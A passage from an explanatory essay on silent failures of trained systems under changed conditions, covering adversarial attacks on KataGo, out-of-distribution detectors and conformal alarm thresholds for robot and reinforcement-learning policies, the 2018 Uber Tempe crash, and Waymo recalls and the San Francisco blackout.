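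Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later networks from this programme, along with two other defences. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might explain the trouble with large rings.

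The table shows how often newly trained attacks won, depending on how many visits the defended program used per move. A dash means the main results give no figure.

| Defence | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 91% | – | – |
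| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% |

The attacks on the first two defences took between 5% and 26% of the computing power used to train the programs they beat. The vision transformer had much less training than KataGo, and less in total than its attacker, but its loss still shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. It also lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

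In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones where KataGo can't immediately capture one in return, because Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier position. KataGo trained with this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

These defences did make attacks harder. The program from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against, and one new attack that worked well at 512 visits almost always failed at 4,096. But what the program learned about one kind of ring didn't carry over reliably to rings of a different size or with a different group inside. An amateur can defend against the larger ring, the final-round attack and the attack on the vision transformer in the same way, by capturing the small inner group first. Against the separately trained ring attack, an amateur only has to avoid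 filling the last liberty of their own group. The program from the nine rounds also seems to have become weaker at ordinary play as it became more resistant, since it lost 66% of its games to the KataGo network it started from.

In the *Go Magic* interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for training examples to cover. The conversation is undated and may be older than the article. KataGo's training site lists stronger networks from March and April 2026, which are newer than any that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so the win rates in the table may not hold for them.

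### Whether it takes an attacker

One objection is that an adversary searching for mistakes is very different from ordinary drift. The ring adversary played about a million training games to find and refine its method, whereas the way a pendulum rusts doesn't depend on which forces its controller handles worst. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. They describe rings of this kind as very uncommon in normal play.

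The objection is right about frequency, because a 97% win rate measures how reliably a trained opponent can force the error, and neither study measured how often KataGo makes it when nobody is trying to cause it. The search for weak points explains why KataGo encountered so many rings, but not why its win estimate stayed above 99% once a ring was on the board. The high estimate came from the network's evaluation of a shape it had rarely encountered, and the same evaluation would apply if the shape arose by accident.

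Go programs also misjudge positions that nobody designed to defeat them. A ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns, is a simple chase across the board whose outcome can depend on stones on the far side. According to Wang and colleagues, many programs misjudge ladders even when they examine thousands of positions, and KataGo avoids the problem only because it has a separate hand-written ladder calculation.

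Another example is a problem from a Japanese collection of the early 1700s, in which a huge group has one liberty left but capturing it immediately would be a mistake. *Updates and a New Run*, a 2019 post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, reports that earlier Go programs "almost completely fail to understand this problem". The composer wanted to test human players, but he also chose the position for its difficulty, so these failures are little evidence of how the programs play everyday games. Wu tried training KataGo on this position alone, and after about half a week it began to find moves he hadn't seen in other analyses.

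## What alarms for trained policies catch and miss

KataGo's win estimate came from the same network that chose its moves, so the two shared their mistakes. Another approach is to attach a separate monitor, called an out-of-distribution detector, to a trained policy. The detector learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when the agent's observations or behaviour differ from it. Haider, Roscher and Herd (2024) propose in *Can you trust your Agent?* to study how much such detectors add to safety, because current reinforcement-learning systems "will fail silently" in unfamiliar situations.

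Some early monitors relied on the agent's own uncertainty. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much outputs varied across several trained copies of an agent's network, and across repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off. They scored each method by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen moment from changed operation gets a higher anomaly score than one from normal operation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, comparing the copies detected a pole four times the usual length with an AUROC of 0.993. On a simulated pendulum, the best result for any method and any change was only 0.727.

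### Four ways to score an agent's experience

Most later detectors compare the agent's experience with recordings of normal operation instead of measuring the policy's confidence. They compute an anomaly score at every step and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, uses prediction error. Several networks learn from normal recordings to predict the next state s′ from the current state and action. During use, each network makes several random predictions, and the score is the squared distance from what actually happened to the closest of them:

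z = min over m and k of ‖s′ − ŝ(m, k)‖²

Here ŝ(m, k) is prediction number k from network m. This comparison would give a rising score on the rusting pendulum, but a plain policy never makes it.

A density detector ignores actions and asks only whether the agent has been in this kind of state before. It places a small hill of probability on each recorded state and averages the hills:

p̂(x) = (1 / (n·hᵈ)) · Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

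A kernel density estimate p̂ places a kernel on each of n recorded states xᵢ, which have d numbers each. K sets the kernel's shape and h sets its width. The alarm score for a state x is −log p̂(x), which is high when x is far from every recorded state. A familiar state that occurs at the wrong moment still has a low score, so the alarm can miss it.

Some agents already contain a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use such a model as its own alarm. The model keeps a memory h of the past and turns each new image x into a compact code z. It can predict z from memory alone, or work it out from the memory and the image together. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two results measures how surprising the image is. There is no alarm as long as

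D[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ D[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | ∅)] − D[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | ∅, x)]

where ∅ is a blank memory. The right-hand side is how much closer the image brings a model with no memory to the full answer. In familiar conditions the memory predicts well and the image is easy to interpret, so the left side is small and the right side large. An unfamiliar scene tends to push both the wrong way. Nobody has to choose a threshold, which matters because a good choice usually requires some idea of what will go wrong.

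On unaltered games and simulated robots, this method had a false-positive rate of at most 1%. It flagged invisible cars in the Atari game Freeway almost immediately. It did much worse on a four-legged robot when the researchers changed the damping (the resistance that slows movement), which is the kind of change that rust causes. The AUROC there was 0.51, barely better than guessing.

The method can also mistake a gap in the agent's experience for a change in the world. An agent that always crossed a small maze from left to right had no reason to look at the back of a door. When it started on the other side, the monitor flagged the door as new. The monitor was right 49% of the time in this test, and 91% of the time after the agent had trained from both sides.

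The fourth approach looks for patterns in the last few readings of each sensor. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) introduces a detector called DEXTER. It computes hundreds of statistics from each sensor's last ten readings, such as the median, the number of peaks and how strongly each reading resembles earlier ones. An isolation forest then repeatedly splits the data at random values. Unusual points end up alone after fewer splits, so the number of splits gives each sensor a score. DEXTER averages these scores over the sensors.

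A further step, called a cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + A(t) − Ā)

A(t) is the current score and Ā is the average score in normal operation. A score that is slightly too high at every step might never trigger an alarm by itself, but the total keeps growing. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold so that about 1% of normal episodes would trigger an alarm.

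### Nine faults on a simulated lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a small craft. At each step, the agent receives eight numbers, including the craft's position, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. It had learned to land well before the tests and did not learn during them. Every detector trained on the same 30 normal episodes. The researchers then introduced nine faults, with 20 episodes for each. Each fault began at step 166 of 500, leaving 334 steps to detect it.

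The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps. The last two columns give the average number of steps before an alarm at the detectors' actual thresholds. An episode with no alarm counts as 334 steps.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Its delay | Shortest delay of any detector |
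|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Readings jump to a new range | Density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 | 73 |
| Engine command sticks | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 | 32 |
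| All movements enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 | 27 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 | 146 |
| Enlargement grows over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 | 81 |

Faults that made the readings look strange were easy to detect. Late readings were hard to detect because each was an ordinary reading from a few steps earlier. The hardest fault enlarged the craft's movements only when the agent chose the main engine. PEDM takes the agent's action into account, so it should suit this fault best, but its AUROC was only 0.636 and its alarm never went off in time to count.

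For the first five faults, the researchers altered the recording after a normal flight. The policy never received the bad readings, so those results measure how unusual the altered recording looks. If a sensor really broke, the policy would respond to the bad readings and the flight would change. The other four faults acted on the craft during flight.

Smaller faults are also harder to detect, and a slowly rusting joint has only a small fault for much of its life. In the table, the "all movements enlarged" fault multiplied each movement by 2.2. When the factor was only 1.15, PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.608, and catching 95% of faulty steps would have meant false alarms on 70% of normal ones.

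PEDM had the highest average AUROC of the eight, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 of the 334 steps. The delay comes from its threshold, which is the highest score in a held-out set of normal steps. One unusually high score in that set makes the threshold very high, so faulty steps usually score higher than normal steps without reaching it. A high AUROC therefore shows that a useful alarm is possible, but someone still has to find a threshold that produces it.

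A short delay can make a detector look better than it is, since a monitor that alarms constantly has no delay. When readings arrived late, the time-series detector raised its first alarm after 73 steps on average, but its AUROC was 0.533. Its score barely separated faulty steps from normal ones, so its alarms were mostly luck. When all movements were enlarged, the same detector had a delay of 27 steps and an AUROC of 0.899.

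#### Why the comparison has to match the time

Computing AUROC by comparing scores from before a fault with scores from after it can be misleading. A lander is high up early in an episode and near the ground later, so its scores can change even when nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues tested this by labelling step 166 of normal flights as the start of a fault. One detector, which measures how quickly similar stretches of flight drift apart, had an AUROC of 0.812 even though there was no fault.

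They therefore compared each faulty step with the same step number in a normal flight. That detector's average AUROC over the nine real faults fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so nearly all of its apparent ability to detect faults had come from distinguishing late steps from early ones. PEDM's average AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

These results come from one game and one trained policy, and the detectors scored each flight after it had ended. The rankings could be quite different for a robot with cameras. A single detector seems less likely to be best everywhere, because the leading methods here test for different things. None of them could detect a change that leaves the observations unchanged, such as the delivery company's new pay scheme.

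### Errors that depend on earlier errors

Most tests before 2024 used faults whose errors were independent from one step to the next, or a constant change such as stronger gravity. Nasvytis and colleagues pointed out that a smudge on a camera lens causes the same kind of error in every image. They trained agents with independent noise in their observations. At a random moment, the noise began to follow

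Y(t) = φ·Y(t − 1) + ε(t)

where ε is fresh noise and φ says how much of the last error carries over. In a second version, the error carried over from two steps earlier. The researchers describe the strength of the noise as unchanged, so only its pattern over time gives the fault away.

PEDM averaged an AUROC of 0.59 on these tests across three simulated tasks. The error in each reading was a normal size, so there was little reason to expect larger one-step prediction errors. DEXTER had the best score in 17 of the 18 settings, with values from 0.60 to 0.99.

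These figures compare steps before and after the fault in the same episode, as did the misleading comparison on the lunar lander. Choosing a random moment for the fault doesn't remove the problem, because the steps after it still come later in the episode. But Nasvytis and colleagues also ran a test in which the agent observed only the noise itself, so a normal episode had no distinct early and late phases that could be mistaken for the effect of a fault. In that test, PEDM scored 0.51 and DEXTER 0.89. With the cumulative sum added, DEXTER raised an alarm after about 20 steps, while PEDM raised none in 200.

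On large, abrupt faults the order reversed, and PEDM did better than DEXTER. On severe Cartpole faults, such as a strong force pushing on the system, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.0 and raised its alarm within three steps, while DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71. On Reacher, a simulated arm, PEDM scored at least 0.95 on four of the five severe faults, but on three of those four its alarm took more than 190 of about 200 steps. The lander results showed the same gap between a good score and a useful alarm.

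DEXTER's long list of statistics may be unnecessary. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced its 794 statistics per sensor with two. One is the mean of the last ten readings. The other is a similarity,

s · exp(−d/σ²)

where d adds up the squared differences between the latest reading and each earlier one, and s and σ are settings. On Cartpole with the new noise pattern, DEEDEE scored between 0.84 and 0.96, about as well as DEXTER. It trained in about two seconds, against 20 minutes for DEXTER. PEDM remained well ahead on most of the severe Reacher faults.

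Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why two statistics with no explicit measure of correlation can detect it. Part of the reason may be that correlated errors cancel less when averaged. With independent errors, the mean of ten readings varies only about 32% as much as a single reading. If φ is 0.95 and the overall strength of the noise stays the same, errors tend to keep the same sign for many steps, and the mean varies about 92% as much as a single reading, almost three times as much as with independent errors. This fits the finding that the mean alone scored at least 0.80 in every one of these Cartpole tests.

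### Setting the alarm on a robot arm

Many robot arms learn by imitating people, and their designers often have recordings of success but few of failure. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a monitor called FAIL-Detect that learns its scores from successful runs only. One score measures how unlikely the current camera images and joint positions would be in a successful run.

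The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a way of turning past scores into a limit with a known error rate. It has to cover the whole run. If a monitor had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently, then 97% of normal runs of 334 steps would contain at least one. Conformal prediction avoids this by recording only the largest deviation in each run:

1. Split the successful runs into two groups. From the first, compute the average score μ(t) at each moment t, and a scale s(t) that can make the band wider where normal runs vary more.
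2. For each run j in the second group, find its largest deviation above the average, D(j) = max over t of (score(t) − μ(t)) / s(t).
3. Sort the N deviations from smallest to largest and take number ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉, rounding up. Call it h. Here α is the false-alarm rate you will accept.
4. During a new run, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds μ(t) + h·s(t).

With 19 runs in the second group and α = 0.05, step 3 picks the largest of the 19 deviations. If a new successful run is the same kind of run as the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest deviation, so the new one sets off the alarm with probability at most 1/20. This holds for any score, even a useless one. Some systems skip the small correction from N to N + 1, and *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) accordingly treats its error rate as approximate.

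The guarantee covers only false alarms on successful runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. With α set to 0.05, FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it let pass) was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages use the best score for each task, so picking one score in advance would probably give a little lower accuracy.

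Later systems differ on whether the threshold should change during a run. *Tri-Info* (2026) argues that a fixed threshold is inadequate because the scores of successful runs change as a task proceeds, and it rescales every run to a common timeline. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a constant threshold because a common timeline makes little sense when some runs take much longer than others.

### When new runs don't resemble the old ones

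The guarantee depends entirely on new runs being "the same kind of run" as the old ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs together would not change their probabilities. *Foresight* (2026), which predicts failures in long robot tasks, describes its exchangeability assumptions as "mild". That is fair for a robot repeating one job in one room, but the assumption is a strong one for a monitor meant to detect changes in the world, because it presumes that no such change has occurred.

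Xu and colleagues tested what happens when the condition fails. One robot had learned to fold a red towel, and they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. Another had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey towels, and they gave it a green one. With thresholds set from normal runs, most scoring methods got worse, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure, including successful ones. They suggest that the successful runs in these settings were often slow or jerky, so some alarms may have been justified. In simulation, thresholds from normal runs still worked after they moved a camera up by ten centimetres mid-run.

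On the real robots, it helped to reset the monitor's thresholds using successful runs from each changed setting. But someone has to know that the setting has changed before they can collect those runs, and the monitor was supposed to detect that change.

Alarms can also miss failures, which is harder to notice than too many alarms, and recent work on vision-language-action policies shows signs of this. These policies are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to predict from the policy's internal features whether the current run will fail. The network is trained on both successful and failed runs, and it was meant to work on tasks outside its training data.

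*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and new tasks. It measured F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and averaged it over nine threshold settings. On the policy π₀, SAFE scored 0.41. Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. SAFE's much lower score suggests that it missed many failures, though an alarm that always sounds would be useless in practice. On a related policy, π₀-FAST, SAFE scored 0.75 and the constant alarm 0.77.

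SAFECAST tries to repair this by training the monitor and setting its threshold on new runs of the policy, with distracting objects added and the instructions reworded. The scores rose to 0.54 for π₀ and 0.81 for π₀-FAST. As with the coin in CoinRun, this method requires someone to guess in advance what will vary. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that it does not restore the guarantee, and that the monitor may still fail on changes unlike the ones they prepared.

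An alarm may correctly flag something unfamiliar that is harmless. Haider and colleagues found it difficult to separate harmless unfamiliar events from potentially unsafe ones. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a second stage, where a model that handles images and text discards deviations that don't threaten the task. This could keep a robot from stopping because of a new tablecloth, but the filter is also a trained model and can have blind spots.

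### Why most alarms about rare changes are false

Suppose that conditions have changed in one episode out of every 1,000. A detector catches 95% of the changed episodes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the normal ones. In 100,000 episodes there are 100 changed ones, and the detector catches 95. There are also 99,900 normal ones, and 4,995 of them set off the alarm. The share of alarms that are correct is

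95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%.

An operator who investigates an alarm will find nothing wrong about 98 times in 100. After a few weeks, many operators would stop investigating, and real failures would go unnoticed even when the alarm sounded.

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,050. To guarantee a rate of α, conformal prediction needs at least 1/α − 1 runs in the second group of step 3 above, which is about 1,050 successful runs under matching conditions. Real-robot runs take so much human time that Xu and colleagues evaluated their monitor on only 50 per task, compared with up to 2,000 in simulation.

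The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common changes are. If a company has just moved its robots to a new building and half of the episodes there involve some important change, 95% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Alarms therefore seem to deserve more attention after a move, a repair or a software update.

An operator also gets more than one chance to detect a lasting change. Suppose the probability that a robot's joint has already rusted is 1 in 1,000. It rises to 1.9% after one alarm, about 27% after alarms in two consecutive episodes, and about 87% after three. These figures assume that false alarms are independent from one episode to the next. If a new tablecloth is triggering the alarm, it will go off every time, and the operator will grow more confident of a fault that doesn't exist. If the joint has rusted, waiting for the third alarm also means letting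 the robot fail for two more episodes.

### What to do when the alarm rings

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. This suits a robot arm folding a towel, which is usually safe when motionless. A lander in mid-air or a car in traffic cannot safely stop where it is, and Nasvytis and colleagues suggest that a driverless car should park at the side of the road instead.

Even a safe stop interrupts work. With the numbers above, there are about 53 unnecessary stops for every useful one. If a stop always prevents the harm, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only when an unchecked failure does more than 53 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. Injuring a person clearly meets that test, while dropping a towel does not. So a warehouse might reasonably let its robots ignore alarms that a hospital would act on, even if both use the same detector.

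Asking a person for help keeps the work going but uses the person's time. If each check takes three minutes, checking the 4,995 false alarms takes about 250 hours, for 95 real changes caught. A helper who receives several alarms at once may also respond too late to some of them.

The third possibility is to fall back on a simpler controller, which avoids both stopping and waiting. Mittag and colleagues mention this as one use for detectors. But the simpler controller has modelling assumptions too. A cautious program designed for a clean joint will also push too weakly on a rusty one. The fallback helps most when it depends on different assumptions from the policy it replaces, such as when it uses a separate sensor.

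All of these responses need an early alarm. On the lander with enlarged movements, PEDM's alarm came on average 297 steps after the fault, when only 37 steps of the episode were left. *SAFE* also lists backtracking, which is only possible if the robot hasn't yet done something it can't undo. Work on timing is fairly recent. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores detectors on whether they identify both the failed run and the moment of failure, but it still sets its threshold from successful runs on tasks it has seen.

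Zollicoffer and colleagues write that, in the longer term, an operator can halt the agent and work out how to retrain it, or the agent can try to adapt while it keeps running. Retraining is much faster if someone knows what went wrong, but current monitors are of little use for finding that out. On the lander, the density detector was the best at catching a stuck engine command, but only because the craft soon drifted into unusual states, and the detector's score gave no indication that the engine was at fault.

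*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a monitor that also identifies the type of failure. On a real robot, one version identified the type correctly 54% of the time on tasks it had trained on and 22% of the time on new tasks, where guessing would have given 20%. An operator called to a robot on a new task would therefore have to diagnose the problem almost from scratch.

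## Driverless cars outside the conditions they were built for

In early driverless test cars, the person in the driver's seat had to notice danger as well as respond to it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Its sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it reported no fault during the trip.

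### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. The software gave every object a label, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other" (unknown), and used the label to assume a goal for the object. For example, it normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It then combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

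| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
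| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to work out which way something was moving, so after each change it treated the woman as a new object with no known direction and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. The software also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", and treated them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

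At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, a label had lasted long enough to build up a history, but the software still wrongly predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the lane. The woman was walking across it. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software assigned goals only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from the person's observed speed, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. According to NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The road itself was not new, since Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

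By 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had planned a path around the object. At 1.2 seconds, steering around it was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at this speed needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was about 47 metres from the point of impact at 2.5 seconds before impact and about 22 metres from it at 1.2 seconds, so a correct prediction at 2.5 seconds would have left just enough room to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

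Uber had also added a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the pause began. By the time the pause ended, the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

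The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least slow down. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate safety practices as a contributing factor. Volvo's built-in emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with this braking on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

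After the crash, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second pause. Uber then replayed the crash's sensor data through the new version, which identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is good evidence that the repair works for this crash, but much weaker evidence that it would work for the next unusual object. The repeated label changes were a sign that the old software had not identified what it was tracking, but their only effect was to erase the woman's earlier positions.

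### Cars that detected the hazard and drove on

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. When it finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it can carry out these recalls by updating the software or restricting where the cars drive, and nobody has to return a car.

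US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and a release dated 20 August changed how it predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path.

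The cars had detected the buses and were already yielding to them, but then responded wrongly. Waymo had replaced one part of its software, and an older part that relied on it began to cause trouble, although the roads and the buses hadn't changed. The broken assumption seems to have been that a car should move if it was predicted to be in the way, which had apparently worked well enough with the old predictions.

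In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus and then drove on. Waymo's field monitoring detected the incident, and engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped school buses. The rate was much more informative than any single case, which could have had many explanations. Police also noticed, and Waymo knows of 12 citations up to 14 November. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and reported no collisions.

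An empty Waymo car showed a similar gap between detection and response on 20 April 2026, when it came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they may slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

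The filing doesn't explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, and the software may have given that risk too much weight compared with the risk of driving into the flood. A better flood detector might not have helped, because the car had already detected the flood.

On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. These measures do not teach a car to stop at floodwater, and they depend on Waymo anticipating where the water will be. In a letter that May, NHTSA listed the permanent remedy as still under development.

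### Cars that drove into closed freeways

In a third recall, some cars apparently failed to recognise the hazard at all. One car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place to improve their response to closures.

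On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. According to the filing, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. In the second case, a car could have detected the cones and still driven between them. The two faults need different repairs, but someone watching from the roadside couldn't tell which had occurred.

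The errors also came in clusters, with five cars making them on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, much as KataGo misjudged thousands of positions in its search in the same way, whereas some of the many people driving past would probably read the closure correctly. Waymo suspended freeway driving again, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

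The new software improves recognition and gives construction zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so the car can respond before it is certain. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered a construction zone. The company began the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

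### Whether unfamiliar conditions were to blame

The filings don't establish that all three recalls involved a trained network encountering something missing from its training data. In all three, Waymo left blank the form's spaces for the cause and for any warning that can occur beforehand.

The filing's account of the school bus failures points to a change in the software. In the flood, the system detected the water, so the fault lay somewhere between detecting it and deciding what to do. That part of the system might be a trained network, hand-written priorities or a mixture of the two. The Phoenix closures are the most likely case of distribution shift, since the cars failed to recognise signs put up for them and other drivers. But an out-of-date map or a badly chosen threshold could produce the same result. The inference that a learned component met unfamiliar data is therefore only moderately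 strong for Phoenix, and it is weaker for the buses and the flood.

All three cases are still silent failures, since the cars drove on and the filings mention no alert from the cars themselves.

### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote human helper to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars on the road.

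The cars had therefore detected the change and had a reasonable response available. In a January filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that traffic signals began to fail around noon but caused its cars no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for help rose far above normal, and helpers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its taxi service and began clearing cars from the streets.

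Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they needed outside help to continue. Many cars must have stopped more than once, although some accounts misreported the figure as more than 1,500 stranded cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, Waymo's staff or first responders retrieved it by hand. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

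The city's account is less favourable. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters arriving at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car out of their way. Later that afternoon, a stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

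The city counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new trips but didn't free the cars already stuck. The agency cautions that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout in its records, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

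The cars requested help, so this failure wasn't silent in the way the school-bus failure was. But a request is of little use if nobody can answer it in time. After the blackout, Waymo set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, which suggests it had no such alert at the time. If so, nothing automatically alerted the company that hundreds of cars were reporting the same problem.

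### Why a small pool of helpers can't cover a whole city

Remote help works well when cars need it rarely and for unrelated reasons. Suppose 800 cars share 20 helpers, who each take a minute and a half on average to handle a request. On an ordinary day each car asks for help once every two hours, so there are 400 requests an hour, which keep ten helpers busy on average. The number of cars needing help at once fluctuates, but it is very unlikely to double. Erlang C, a standard formula for call centres, implies that only about one request in 270 has to wait.

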